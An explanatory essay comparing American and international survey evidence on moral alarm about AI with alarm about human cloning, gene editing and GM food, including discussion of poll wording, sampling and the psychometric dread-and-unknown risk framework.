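# Why public moral alarm about AI differs from alarm about human cloning and genetic engineering

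## What is being compared and how public alarm is measured

Public alarm about a technology is widespread worry about it, condemnation of it, or both. Human cloning and genetic engineering have caused alarm for decades, and artificial intelligence (AI) causes it now, but the cases look quite different. Every time Gallup has asked since 2001, more than four in five American adults have called cloning humans morally wrong, although nobody has reliably reported the birth of a cloned child. For AI, 52% of Americans told the Pew Research Center (2026) that its growing use in daily life made them more concerned than excited. Yet in a Quinnipiac University poll of March 2026, reported by TechSpot, only 27% said that they had never used AI tools.

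The question is why alarm about AI differs from alarm about cloning and genetic engineering, and whether the difference matters for people seeking public support for AI safety measures. There are four main explanations, all of which could be partly right. One is that people fear whatever seems catastrophic, uncontrollable and new, and these technologies seem that way to different degrees. Another is that cloning breaks a moral rule about how human beings should come into existence, whereas most uses of AI break no rule that people feel strongly about. A third is that people are less alarmed by a technology they use every day and whose benefits they can see. The fourth is that the media, experts, campaign groups and governments strengthen public concern about some hazards and let it fade about others.

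### The technologies

The National Research Council's *Scientific and Medical Aspects of Human Reproductive Cloning* (2002) defines reproductive cloning as the deliberate production of genetically identical individuals. In the usual method, a scientist replaces an egg's chromosomes with the nucleus of a body cell from the animal or person to be copied, then stimulates the egg to divide. If an early embryo develops, the scientist transfers it to a uterus, and a pregnancy may follow. Researchers in Scotland used this method to produce Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell, and announced her birth in 1997.

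A clone would differ from the original person, as identical twins, who are natural clones, differ from each other. The National Research Council expected the clone of an adult to differ more than twins do, since the two would develop in different wombs and grow up in different decades.

Research cloning, also called therapeutic cloning, starts with the same transfer of a nucleus into an egg, but scientists don't place the embryo in a uterus. They instead take stem cells from it, which destroys it, in the hope of growing tissue that a patient's immune system will accept. People who object to destroying embryos therefore have a reason to oppose research cloning that is unrelated to copying a person.

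Cloning copies an organism's genes, while genetic engineering alters them. Gene editing of body cells changes DNA in a patient's tissue, such as the blood-forming cells of someone with sickle cell disease, and the patient's children don't inherit the change. Heritable gene editing changes the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm, so the change passes to descendants. The same molecular tools can be used for both, and the moral argument is mostly about the descendants. Genetically modified food, which Americans have eaten since the 1990s, comes from crops or animals whose DNA scientists have altered, such as maize with a bacterial gene that makes it poisonous to certain insects.

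AI is harder to define because people encounter it in several forms. Chatbots answer questions and write text on request. Agents are AI systems that carry out a task over many steps, such as writing and testing a piece of software, with little supervision. People also hear forecasts, mostly through the news, of systems more capable than humans at nearly everything. Someone who hears "AI" in a survey may have any of these in mind. Second Raven's *What Do People Really Think About AI?*, a newsletter article, describes a rerun of an existing poll on 500 US adults, with follow-up interviews, which found that respondents were judging different things when asked about "AI". The poll was small, but this finding is hard to dispute.

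The phrase "human cloning" seems to bring a more definite picture to mind. *Americans Register Strong Feelings on Cloning Issue* (Lyons, 2004) compares two Gallup surveys. In 2004, 9% called human cloning morally acceptable when the question did not specify a type. In 2002, 8% favoured cloning meant to result in the birth of a human being, while 51% favoured cloning adult human cells for medical research. Lyons inferred that most people who hear the phrase on its own think of a baby, though one respondent took "cloning" to mean stem cell work and called it "absolutely necessary".

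### Five attitudes under one word

Commentators use "alarm" for at least five attitudes, and pollsters measure them with different questions.

Perceived danger is a judgement about how likely harm is and how bad it would be. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of public preferences on regulation, measured it by asking people to rate AI on a seven-point scale from "always an opportunity" to "always a risk" for society.

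Moral condemnation is the judgement that a practice is wrong. Gallup measures it by asking whether a practice is morally acceptable or morally wrong. The question begins "Regardless of whether or not you think it should be legal" (Gallup, 2002) to separate moral judgements from views about the law.

General concern is an overall mood about a technology and its spread. Pew measures it by asking whether people feel excited or concerned, a question that doesn't distinguish worry about jobs from worry about cheating in schools or human extinction.

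Salience is how much an issue matters to respondents when nobody has prompted them. Surveys can easily overstate it by naming the issue, which brings it to mind. After the 2008 presidential election, according to Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions*, 58% of respondents picked the economy from a list as the issue that had mattered most to their vote, but only 35% named it when they answered in their own words. The share could shrink much more for an issue that mattered less to voters than the economy did in 2008.

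Support for restriction is a view about what governments should do, from safety rules to an outright ban. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, just under two-thirds of adults backed an immediate pause in its development until it is proven safe. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* asked about regulation separately from risk, so it could identify respondents who see a risk but want no rules, or who want rules but see no risk.

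Marion, an invented respondent, shows how widely these can differ. She is 58, keeps a hospital's accounts and uses a chatbot most days.

| | Human cloning | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived danger | Low. She cannot think who would be hurt | High. She expects to lose work to it and has read that it could end in catastrophe |
| Moral condemnation | High. Nobody should make a copy of a person | Low. It is a tool |
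| General concern | Low. She has not thought about it in years | Middling. It worries her and saves her an hour a day |
| Salience | None | Low. She votes on health costs |
| Support for restriction | High. She wants a ban | Fairly high. She wants safety tests, and would oppose a ban |

A pollster who asked Marion the moral question would correctly record her as alarmed by cloning and untroubled by AI, while one who asked her about danger would correctly record the opposite.

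With cloning, it mattered little whether pollsters asked about harm or morality, because the answers were similar. In 1997, Gallup found that 87% thought human cloning would be bad for humanity and 88% thought it morally wrong. But matching totals do not prove that everyone objects on moral grounds. One of the people Lyons interviewed, a 73-year-old from Washington, said that cloning animals or humans for reproduction is always wrong, but did not consider this a moral or religious issue: "It's not natural and I can see no purpose to it". Some people with similar objections presumably told Gallup that cloning was morally wrong.

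### Who answers the survey

In a probability sample, pollsters select people at random, with known odds of selection. Gallup (2026) dialled random telephone numbers to reach the 1,001 adults in its May survey of moral values, which had a margin of error of four percentage points. Pew uses a standing panel, recruited mostly by writing to randomly chosen addresses. Its June 2026 survey covered 3,488 panel members, with a margin of error of 1.8 points. Both pollsters weight the answers so that groups who respond less often count in proportion to their share of the population.

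Opt-in panels take volunteers, who come through advertisements or through websites that pay for completed surveys. They are cheap and fast. Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* compares three samples of each kind, with 29,937 interviews in 2021, against 28 figures known from government data. The average error was 2.6 percentage points for the probability-based panels and 5.8 for the opt-in samples. Among adults under 30, it was 3.6 and 11.2. Much of the opt-in error came from people who click through without reading. In those samples, 8% of adults answered "yes" to at least ten of sixteen unrelated questions. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, cites an opt-in poll in which 20% of young Americans agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. When Pew put the question to its own panel, the figure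 was 3%. Opt-in results on what young people think of AI are especially suspect for the same reason.

Enns and Marshall (2026), in *Probability-Based Samples Can No Longer Serve as the Heuristic*, argue that the preference for probability samples is out of date because such sampling no longer guarantees accuracy. Both work for a firm that sells probability and opt-in surveys, so they have a commercial interest in the question, but Pew's own test partly supports them: all three probability panels overstated turnout in the 2020 election by eight or nine points, and the opt-in samples came much closer. Probability samples are still safer for estimating how many people hold a view. Opt-in panels are better suited to experiments, in which researchers randomly assign respondents to different versions of a question and compare the groups.

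### What the question asks

In May 2026, 86% of Gallup's respondents called human cloning "morally wrong". A month later, 52% of Pew's respondents said they were "more concerned than excited" about AI. The 34-point difference is meaningless as a measure of how many more people are alarmed by cloning, partly because one question is about wrongness and the other about mood.

The two questions also allow different answers. Gallup's interviewers read out two answers and record "depends on the situation" only when a respondent volunteers it, as 1% did in 2026. Pew offers "equally concerned and excited", and 37% chose it. *Effect of Branching Middle Responses in Dichotomous Polar Scales in Web Surveys* (Suzer Gurtekin, 2022) reports that between 11 and 49% of people in telephone surveys will choose a middle answer if they hear it but would not have volunteered it. It is unknown how many of Gallup's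 86% would choose "depends on the situation" if interviewers read it out.

Excluding the middle group doesn't help either, because it assumes that those people, if pushed, would split as the others did. It would put AI level with cloning, since 85% of those who took a side in Pew's survey were on the concerned side. The share was lower when Quinnipiac asked people in March 2026 to choose between more harm and more good from AI. By Roser's account, 62% of those who chose said more harm (55% to 34% among all respondents). Roser compared five probability-based surveys from 2026, each with its own wording, and negative views outnumbered positive ones in all of them. Opinion on AI is therefore clearly more negative than positive, but any single percentage depends heavily on the form of the question.

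Wording can greatly change the answers to poll questions about human cloning. In May 2001, 89% told Gallup that human cloning should not be allowed, and in May 2002, 85% told CBS News that scientists should not be allowed to do it. Between those two polls, only 54% favoured "an outright ban" in a January 2002 survey for NBC News/Wall Street Journal, and 53% told Gallup in April 2002 that they favoured a law to prohibit human cloning. Part of the explanation must be that a general ban would also cover research cloning. When Gallup offered an exception for research in January 2003, 34% chose it and 59% still wanted a ban. "Prohibit" also sounds harsher than "not allow", and survey researchers have long found that people are more reluctant to endorse the harsher wording.

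A second version of Gallup's April 2002 question added "or are you unsure?". A quarter of respondents said they were unsure, and support for the law fell to 39%. An effect that large is unusual. Elkjær and Wlezien (2024), in *Estimating public opinion from surveys*, gave half of 4,810 Americans a "don't know" option on eight policy questions. When the option changed the estimate of public opinion, it generally did so by one to three points, mainly on less prominent issues and among people who knew little about politics. Superhuman AI is probably one of the less familiar issues, so polls about it that leave out "don't know" will record some guesses as opinions.

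Smaller features of a questionnaire also affect the answers. People tend to agree with statements, as Pew's guide warns, so asking whether they agree that AI "requires regulation" will overstate support for regulation. Gallup's interviewers read the cloning question aloud, in a list that also includes adultery, polygamy and suicide, which encourages a moral answer. Pew's respondents, by contrast, mostly answer alone at a screen. Gallup's *Moral Acceptability Falls for Several Behaviors* covers all twenty practices on the 2026 list, which does not include AI.

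Comparisons over time are safer if the question's wording stays the same. McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, report that the share of people more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in 2026. Pew worded the 2021 question differently, with a short definition and the phrase "artificial intelligence computer programs". The change in wording cannot explain the rise, because the figure under the current wording was still only 38% in December 2022. To compare cloning with AI directly, a pollster would have to ask the same people the same question about both.

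## What surveys show about cloning, genetic engineering and AI

### Human and animal cloning

Gallup has published results from 25 May polls on Americans' views of human cloning since 2001. In the first, 7% of adults called cloning humans morally acceptable and 88% called it morally wrong. Acceptance rose gradually to 16% in 2018, then fell to 9% by May 2026, when 86% called cloning morally wrong. That share has stayed between 81% and 90% in every poll.

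| May poll | Cloning humans: acceptable | Cloning humans: wrong | Cloning animals: acceptable | Cloning animals: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 7% | 88% | 31% | 63% |
| 2003 | 8% | 90% | 29% | 68% |
| 2010 | 9% | 88% | 31% | 63% |
| 2018 | 16% | 81% | 40% | 57% |
| 2022 | 11% | 85% | 38% | 59% |
| 2025 | 8% | 87% | 34% | 59% |
| 2026 | 9% | 86% | 27% | 64% |

Acceptance of human cloning probably rose slightly in the 2010s. Each poll has a margin of error of about four points, so a change of two or three points from one year to the next means little, but acceptance was at least 12% in every poll from 2013 to 2021 and 11% or less in every poll before 2011. Even at the peak, five times as many Americans thought human cloning was wrong as accepted it.

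Americans have always been more tolerant of cloning animals than humans, though a majority has called animal cloning wrong in every poll. Gallup found that acceptance fell seven points in 2026 to a record low of 27%, with a 13-point drop among Democrats. The fall may have little to do with cloning itself, because acceptance of birth control, gambling, sex between teenagers and having a baby outside marriage also fell by six to nine points in the same poll. Either people were judging many kinds of behaviour more strictly in 2026 or the sample happened to contain stricter people. Scientists have been cloning mammals from adult cells for three decades, yet fewer Americans accept animal cloning now than in 2001.

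In 2002 Gallup asked about cloning for several purposes, and support varied far more from one purpose to another than the yearly figures ever have over time. Most people (59%) favoured cloning human organs or body parts for transplants, but only 38% favoured cloning endangered species to save them from extinction, and 15% favoured cloning pets. More people opposed cloning pets (82%) than cloning human embryos for medical research (61%), although cloning a pet destroys no human embryo. Respondents seem to have judged the purpose as well as the technique, and many must have thought cloning a pet was frivolous.

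Producing a baby was the least popular purpose for cloning, with 90% opposed. In a January 2003 Gallup poll, 86% said cloning that results in the birth of a human being should be illegal, while only 53% to 59% backed a general ban in other polls of the time. When the question specified a birth, opinion about the law was almost as one-sided as opinion about the morality.

Concern for embryos cannot be the whole objection to human cloning. In a May 2026 Gallup poll, 59% of respondents called medical research using stem cells from human embryos morally acceptable, while 86% rejected human cloning. At least 45% must therefore have accepted the research but rejected cloning.

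### Gene editing

Opinion on gene editing depends mainly on its purpose. *Public Views of Gene Editing for Babies* (Funk and Hefferon, 2018) describes a Pew survey in which 72% of Americans said that changing an unborn baby's genes to treat a serious disease it would have at birth was appropriate, while 27% said that this took technology too far. 60% supported editing to reduce a baby's risk of a disease later in life. But 80% found editing to raise a baby's intelligence unacceptable, according to Progress Educational Trust's *Majority of Americans support human genome editing poll finds*.

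Three years later, Pew got a much less favorable answer. *AI and Human Enhancement* (Rainie, Funk and colleagues, 2022) reports a November 2021 survey of 10,260 American adults. Pew asked whether widespread editing of embryos to greatly reduce a baby's risk of serious disease would be good or bad for society. 30% said it would be a good idea, 30% said it would be a bad idea, and 39% were unsure.

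The 60% and 30% figures are not directly comparable because the questions were different. The first was about whether a use was appropriate, while the second was about a society in which the use was widespread, and included "not sure" as an answer. The gap is therefore not good evidence that support collapsed, even though a Chinese scientist had announced the first babies from edited embryos in November 2018. Pew asked a more similar pair of questions in 2016 and 2021 and found no change. In both years, 48% said they would want this kind of editing for their own baby. The share was slightly lower among parents with a child under 18 in 2021, at 42%.

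People agreed far more about using gene editing to treat existing disease or improve a baby's looks than about using it to reduce a baby's risk of disease. In 2021, 71% favoured editing to treat a disease that a person already has, and 10% opposed it. Only 5% favoured editing to make a baby more attractive, and 74% opposed it. On reducing a baby's risk of disease, 52% thought the idea went too far and was "meddling with nature", while 46% thought it no different from other ways in which humans try to better themselves. Among highly religious adults, 72% saw it as meddling with nature, against 36% of the least religious. Of all respondents, 84% expected that even if some people used the technique properly, others would use it in morally unacceptable ways, which suggests that part of the unease about preventing disease is about the uses that might follow.

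Europeans appear rather more favourable. For Progress Educational Trust's *Fertility, Embryo Research and Genome Editing* (2026), the polling company Ipsos surveyed 8,688 people aged 16 to 75 in four countries in February 2026. It asked about editing embryos for three purposes:

| Support / oppose | To eliminate a severe condition, such as cystic fibrosis, in a child | To eliminate a common, manageable condition, such as asthma, in a child | For research only, with no pregnancy |
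|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 52% / 16% | 39% / 25% | 48% / 19% |
| Netherlands | 55% / 22% | 44% / 30% | 49% / 25% |
| Spain | 53% / 12% | 45% / 16% | 49% / 14% |
| Italy | 46% / 18% | 37% / 23% | 44% / 19% |

None of the four countries allows anyone to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo, yet supporters outnumbered opponents in all four, for every purpose. There are reasons to discount this a little. Ipsos used online samples with quotas for age, gender, region and working status, which are less reliable than random samples. The Progress Educational Trust is a charity that has successfully campaigned to loosen British law on fertility treatment. More importantly, the question mentioned "the resulting child" but not that child's descendants. In Pew's 2021 survey, 48% of Americans said that editing a baby's genes would be more acceptable if the effects did not pass to future generations,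 so support would probably have been lower if the question had stated that the changes would be inherited.

The European respondents were also more willing to accept edited embryos in treatment than in research. The charity calls this a conundrum, since the research has to come first. Pew Research Center's *Biotechnology Research Viewed With Caution Globally* (2020) reported something similar from surveys in 20 countries and territories in 2019 and 2020. A median of 63% (the middle figure when the places are ranked) called research on gene editing a misuse of technology, yet about seven in ten accepted editing to treat a disease that a baby would have at birth. Far fewer, 14%, accepted editing for intelligence. *A Misleading Poll on Human Genetic Technologies*, from the advocacy group Center for Genetics and Society, criticised Pew's wording. The phrase "research on gene editing" gives respondents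 no benefit to weigh against their unease, whereas the question about treatment gives them a sick baby to consider. According to Courthouse News, approval of gene editing was highest in India, at 56%, and Hindus and Muslims there were equally likely to approve.

People's stated views on which purposes are acceptable may also be a poor guide to what they would do. The Uehiro Oxford Institute's *People say they would not want to test embryos for traits* (2026) describes a study of embryo testing, not editing, with more than 2,000 people in the United States and China. Most participants said they were more comfortable testing for a disease than for a trait such as low IQ or antisocial behaviour. When researchers showed them such information and asked them to pick an embryo, this distinction largely disappeared. Polls that show overwhelming opposition to enhancing intelligence may therefore overstate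 how firmly people would refuse it for their own children.

### Genetically modified food

People worry about genetically modified (GM) food for a different reason, that it might make them ill. In nearly every place Pew surveyed in 2019 and 2020, more people thought GM food unsafe to eat than safe. The medians were 48% for unsafe and 13% for safe, while 37% said they didn't know enough to judge. Pew Research Center's *Publics express a mix of views on AI* (2020), a chapter of the survey's main report, gives figures by country. Russians were the most suspicious, with 70% calling GM food unsafe and 9% calling it safe. Australians split evenly, at 31% each. In Japan and the Netherlands, where GM food is less common, about half had no opinion.

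Distrust of GM food may be only partly about genetics, since many respondents apparently distrust any food that technology has visibly altered. Pew asked the same people about fruit and vegetables grown with pesticides and about food with artificial preservatives, and a median of 53% called each unsafe, slightly more than for GM food. People who knew more about science tended to be less suspicious. Among Dutch people with some education beyond secondary school, 50% of those who had taken at least three science courses considered GM food safe, compared with 27% of those who had taken fewer.

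### AI

When Pew first asked Americans how they felt about AI, in November 2021, 37% were more concerned than excited, 18% were more excited than concerned, and 45% felt both equally. By June 2026 the shares were 52%, 9% and 37%. The concerned share grew by 15 points, while the other two shrank by similar amounts, 9 and 8 points.

Roser describes the change as a ratio, which rose from about two concerned people for every excited one to more than five. The ratio is correct but makes the change look larger than it was, because few people were excited to begin with. If the excited share had stayed at 18%, the same rise in concern would have raised the ratio only to about three to one.

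Concern about AI rose in one jump. Pew's figure was still 38% in December 2022, just after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and it was 52% by August 2023. It was 52% again in June 2026, although AI had become far more capable by then.

Other American surveys from 2026 had similar results. In May, Gallup and Bentley University also offered a middle answer, and again only 9% chose the positive one. In October, Ipsos, polling for ABC News and the *Washington Post*, asked whether AI was good or bad for society. Roser reports that some 17% called it "extremely bad" and 2% "extremely good". Negative feeling about AI is much stronger than positive feeling, but only a minority hold extremely negative views.

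The most alarming figure comes from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September. Asked "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?", 38% of respondents said they were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned, 73% in all. Roser takes this to mean that most Americans believe AI might threaten humanity's survival. That is probably right, but a person can be "somewhat concerned" that something "could potentially" happen while thinking it very unlikely. The 38% who were very concerned are a better measure of serious worry, and that is still a strikingly large share for a possibility of this kind.

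It's less clear what these people imagine happening. When Quinnipiac asked which worried them more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents doing so on their own. Some of the 73% are presumably thinking of terrorists or hostile governments with powerful AI tools. The poll followed public warnings about rogue AI agents, but people were no gloomier about AI on the one question that Quinnipiac repeated. In September, 53% thought AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, compared with 55% in March.

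Americans are among the people most worried about AI in a 2025 Pew survey of 25 countries, which IT-Online summarised. About half of adults in the United States, Italy, Australia, Brazil and Greece were more concerned than excited, compared with a median of 34% across all 25 countries. A median of 42% were equally concerned and excited, and 16% were more excited than concerned. Excitement was not the most common answer in any country.

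### Surveys that asked about both

These polls asked different people different questions. A few surveys have avoided the problem of different people by covering AI and biotechnology together. They include Pew's survey of 20 countries and territories and the World Risk Poll, which Gallup conducts for a British charity, the Lloyd's Register Foundation (2020). In 2019 the World Risk Poll asked people in 142 countries whether AI, GM food and nuclear power would mostly help or mostly harm people over the next 20 years. The foundation asked about AI again in 2021 and reported the results in *The world is split on its trust in artificial intelligence*. In November 2021, Pew asked Americans the same question about several uses of AI and several changes to the human body.

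| Survey | Technology | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, 20 countries and territories, October 2019 to March 2020 (medians) | AI | Mostly a good or a bad thing for society? | 53% good, 33% bad |
| | GM food | Safe or unsafe to eat? | 13% safe, 48% unsafe |
| | Research on gene editing | An appropriate use or a misuse of technology? | 63% misuse |
| | Animal cloning | An appropriate use or a misuse of technology? | About two-thirds misuse |
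| World Risk Poll, 142 countries, 2019 | GM food | Mostly help or mostly harm people in the next 20 years? | 48% harm |
| World Risk Poll, 121 countries, 2021 | AI | Mostly help or mostly harm people in the next 20 years? | 39% help, 28% harm |
| Rainie and colleagues, United States, November 2021 | Police use of facial recognition | A good or a bad idea for society? | 46% good, 27% bad |
| | Driverless cars | A good or a bad idea for society? | 26% good, 44% bad |
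| | Gene editing to reduce a baby's risk of disease | A good or a bad idea for society? | 30% good, 30% bad |
| | Brain implants for faster thinking | A good or a bad idea for society? | 13% good, 56% bad |

The AI figures all predate ChatGPT, so they are out of date, but they give a starting point. In 2019, Pew's interviewers described AI as computer systems designed to imitate human behaviour, and few respondents had knowingly used one. Of the four technologies in the table from Pew's international survey, AI was the least alarming around 2020, and animal cloning and gene-editing research were the most alarming. The World Risk Poll fits this ranking, though its two global figures come from different years.

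The contrast was often sharper outside the West. In Russia, 52% thought AI had been good for society, while 70% thought GM food unsafe. In India, 67% approved of AI and a majority thought GM food unsafe. Approval of AI was also high in Singapore (72%), South Korea (69%), Taiwan (66%) and Japan (65%). The Netherlands was almost evenly divided (48% good, 46% bad), and in France only 37% called AI a good thing. CGTN's *British charity research shows people in China feel safer* (2020) reports that, in the World Risk Poll, people in China were slightly more worried than the world average about GM food and less worried about AI. CGTN is a Chinese state broadcaster and has a reason to portray the public as content, but its report is consistent with Pew's results from China's neighbours.

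Worries about GM food and AI were also often strongest in different countries. ISAAA's *Higher Income Nations See Harm in GM Food* (2020), a summary by an organisation that promotes biotech crops, reports that people in richer countries were more likely to expect harm from GM food, while people in poorer countries more often thought it would help. With AI, the Lloyd's Register Foundation found optimism in centres of the technology industry and distrust in low-income regions. North America is an exception, since the Oxford Internet Institute's *Global public opinion split on benefits of AI finds new Oxford study* reports that North Americans and Latin Americans were the most sceptical about AI in 2019. If one general suspicion of new technology lay behind both worries, the same countries should have been anxious about both, but often they weren't. Views of AI also varied by occupation. In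 an analysis of the same AI data, the Oxford Commission on AI and Good Governance (2020) found that 47% of business and government executives were confident that automated decisions would mostly help society, against 35% of workers in manufacturing and in services.

Opinions on AI and GM food were similar in some ways. Women were less positive than men about AI in most of the 20 places Pew surveyed, and in 12 of them women were more likely than men to think GM food unsafe. Left-right politics had little to do with opinions on either at the time.

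Pew's 2021 survey of Americans allows the most direct comparison because it asked the same question about AI and biotechnology. Pew randomly assigned each respondent to either uses of AI or changes to the human body, so the two groups should have been alike. Neither technology was consistently more popular. Gene editing for a baby's health was more popular than driverless cars but less popular than facial recognition by the police. Respondents wanted extra caution for both technologies, with 87% saying that driverless cars should meet higher safety standards than ordinary cars and 80% saying that gene editing for babies should meet higher standards than other medical treatments.

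Pew also asked whether three changes to human abilities amounted to meddling with nature. For chips implanted in the brain, 63% said yes. But 62% said that robotic exoskeletons, powered frames that workers wear to lift heavy loads, were no different from other ways people better themselves. The exoskeletons in the question had AI built in, which didn't seem to bother most people. At least in 2021, people's objections had more to do with the human body than with machine intelligence.

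### A difference in amount or in kind

The most obvious difference between these attitudes is how much they change over time. The share of Americans who call human cloning wrong was already 88% in 1997 and has stayed within a nine-point range for 25 years. Concern about AI rose by 14 points in about eight months. Opinion on editing one's own baby hardly changed between 2016 and 2021, but it was split about evenly.

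Alarm about AI has moved closer to the level of alarm about human cloning but has not reached it. Expected harm is the nearest thing to a shared measure. In 1997, 87% of Americans thought human cloning would be bad for humanity, while in September 2026, 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. A question about AI's effect on humanity would probably produce a higher figure, given how many people are concerned about human survival. Still, about a third of Americans expect AI to do more good than harm, while hardly anyone has ever expected that of human cloning.

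Opinion on AI also seems to differ in kind from opinion on human cloning, because it varies with the use. Most people reject a cloned baby outright, and only 1% of Gallup's respondents in 2026 volunteered that it depends on the situation. Opinion on gene editing is more like opinion on AI. In one survey, support for gene editing ranged from 5% for making a baby more attractive to 71% for treating a sick patient.

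The test is not quite fair, however, because it compares a single act, cloning humans, with the whole field of AI. Opinion on cloning looked more like opinion on AI when Gallup asked about specific purposes in 2002 and found support ranging from 8% to 59%. And some uses of AI are nearly as unpopular as cloning. In Pew's 2021 survey, 70% of Americans opposed letting computer programs make the final decision about which patients get a medical treatment, and 12% were in favour. Unlike cloning, that use has not been the subject of an annual survey question for 25 years, so it's impossible to say whether opposition to it is as settled.

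The polls are weakest at measuring people's reasons. In 2021, Pew asked respondents to explain their feelings about AI in their own words. One woman in her 60s wrote, "It's just not normal", and complained that AI was taking over things people should do themselves. Her objection resembles that of the 73-year-old who told Gallup that cloning was "not natural", but the answers to Pew's main question don't distinguish this kind of objection from practical worries.

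## The view that dread and unfamiliarity drive alarm

On this view, a technology alarms people when it seems catastrophic and beyond their control, or when its dangers seem new and poorly understood. The number of people it kills matters much less. The idea grew out of disputes over nuclear power, pesticides and other hazards in the 1960s and 1970s, when researchers wanted to know how safe a technology had to be before the public would accept it.

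Chauncey Starr, an American engineer, tried to answer that question in 1969 with statistics. He assumed that society had found by trial and error roughly the right balance between risk and benefit for familiar activities, so existing risks reveal what people will accept. *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception*, a paper by Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein from the early 1980s, summarises the results. Acceptable risk rose with roughly the cube of the benefit, so people would accept about eight times the risk for twice the benefit. For the same benefit, they would also accept about 1,000 times more risk from something they chose to do, such as skiing, than from something imposed on them, such as food preservatives.

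Starr's assumption is easy to doubt, since people may put up with a risk only because they have never heard of it. In 1978 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues, including Paul Slovic, instead asked people directly about risks. In their method, which became known as the psychometric paradigm, people rate many hazards on many scales, and researchers reduce the ratings to a few underlying dimensions.

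### How researchers map hazards

Fischhoff's team gave members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon and their husbands questionnaires on 30 activities and technologies, including nuclear power, handguns, vaccinations and bicycles. In 2013, Fox-Glassman and Weber repeated the study online with 75 Americans, keeping the wording as close to the original as they could (*What makes risk acceptable?*, 2016).

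Participants first judged either the benefits of each item or its risk of causing death. Those judging risk gave 10 to the least risky item and scored the others against it, so an item that seemed five times as risky got 50. Next, participants judged whether each risk was acceptable and, if not, how many times safer the item would have to be. Finally, they rated every item on nine seven-point scales. One scale ran from risks people can think about calmly to risks they have "great dread for", "on the level of a gut reaction".

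The researchers then averaged the answers into a table with one row for each hazard and one column for each scale. Many of the columns contained similar information. Hazards that people considered voluntary, for example, also tended to seem controllable and well known. Factor analysis is a way of finding such overlaps. The first step is to find the weights w, whose squares add up to 1, that maximise w′Rw, where R is the table of correlations between the nine scales. The maximum, λ, is the variance of the weighted combination of scales. The nine standardised scales have a total variance of 9, so the combination accounts for λ/9 of it. The next step is to find a second combination in the same way, with the added condition that it is uncorrelated with the first.

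In the 2013 data, the first factor explained 47% of the variance (eigenvalue 4.23) and the second explained 37% (eigenvalue 3.31). Two scores for each hazard could therefore replace the nine ratings with a loss of only 16% of the variance. In the 1978 data, the two factors explained 59% and 21%.

Researchers name the factors by looking at which scales go with each one. Dread risk covers hazards that people find frightening, catastrophic, fatal and beyond their control. Unknown risk covers those that seem new, unobservable, delayed in their effects and poorly understood by science or by the people exposed. The results don't fit these labels perfectly. In 1978, the ratings for dread and catastrophe went more with the first factor, which was mostly about the unknown, and the second was mainly about whether an accident would be fatal. The more familiar division into dread and unknown risk came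 from later studies with more hazards and scales, which Slovic presented in his 1987 *Science* article, *Perception of Risk*.

The best-known version of this view maps dozens of hazards based on 18 scales, with dread on one axis and the unknown on the other. DNA technology was high on both, as were nuclear reactors and radioactive waste, while bicycles and power mowers were low on both. The map included neither human cloning nor AI.

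A hazard's position on the map predicted how risky ordinary people thought it was and how strictly they wanted the government to regulate it. Dread was the more important factor. The higher a hazard scored on dread, the more people wanted its risks reduced and the more strictly they wanted it regulated. Experts' judgements depended much less on a hazard's position and followed the expected number of deaths per year. The League of Women Voters ranked nuclear power first of the 30 hazards for risk, while experts ranked it twentieth and motor vehicles first. Ordinary people differed from experts because they meant more than deaths by "risk". They gave fairly accurate estimates of annual deaths when researchers asked for them, so ignorance of the death toll doesn't explain the gap.

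The map also helps explain why small accidents can cause great alarm. Slovic and colleagues asked 78 students to imagine accidents involving 30 hazards, each killing one or two people, and to rate how far each accident would serve as a warning of worse to come. The ratings correlated at 0.92 with a combination of the two factors. A death in a genetics laboratory would therefore worry people far more than a death on a bicycle.

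The view that dread and unfamiliarity drive alarm has a good record. It explains why people fear technologies that have killed few people, and it placed genetic engineering among the most worrying technologies more than a decade before Dolly the sheep and before GM food reached the shops.

### Human cloning, GM food and AI on nine scales

The largest recent study of this kind, *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception* (Hussain, Mata and Wulff, 2024), presents the Basel Risk Norms, a set of ratings of 1,004 possible sources of risk collected online from English speakers. One group of 1,506 people rated how risky or safe the items were, and another group of 2,360 rated them on nine scales much like those of 1978. The items included "artificial intelligence", and collection ended in October 2022, shortly before the release of ChatGPT.

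The table below rates human cloning, GM food and two versions of AI on the nine Basel scales. The scores are illustrative guesses, not survey results. A score of 1 means the first description fits completely, and 7 means the second does.

| Scale | Human cloning | GM food | Voice assistant | Superhuman AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary to involuntary | 4 | 5 | 3 | 7 |
| Death immediate to delayed | 4 | 6 | 4 | 5 |
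| Known to unknown, for people exposed | 6 | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| Known to unknown, for science | 5 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Controllable to uncontrollable | 5 | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| New to old | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Kills one at a time to kills many at once | 1 | 3 | 2 | 7 |
| Calm to dread | 5 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| Not fatal to fatal | 3 | 2 | 1 | 7 |

The average of the scores for control, catastrophe, dread and fatality is a rough measure of dread risk. It is 2.0 for the voice assistant, 3.0 for GM food, 3.5 for human cloning and 6.8 for superhuman AI. On the same four scales, the real ratings from Fox-Glassman and Weber average 5.7 for nuclear power and 3.1 for food preservatives.

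Other people would choose different scores, but it is hard to give human cloning an average close to nuclear power's. Even with the maximum score for gut-level dread, cloning's average would rise only to 4.0, because a cloning accident would harm one mother or child at a time and would not threaten the general public. Some of the questions also barely apply to cloning, since it isn't obvious who is "exposed" to it or whether a clone is exposed voluntarily.

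Respondents could rate AI almost anywhere on the scales of dread and unfamiliarity, depending on what they have in mind. They will place it near food colouring if they picture a voice assistant, but beyond nuclear power if they picture a machine more capable than humans at everything. A single average for "artificial intelligence" therefore combines ratings of very different technologies.

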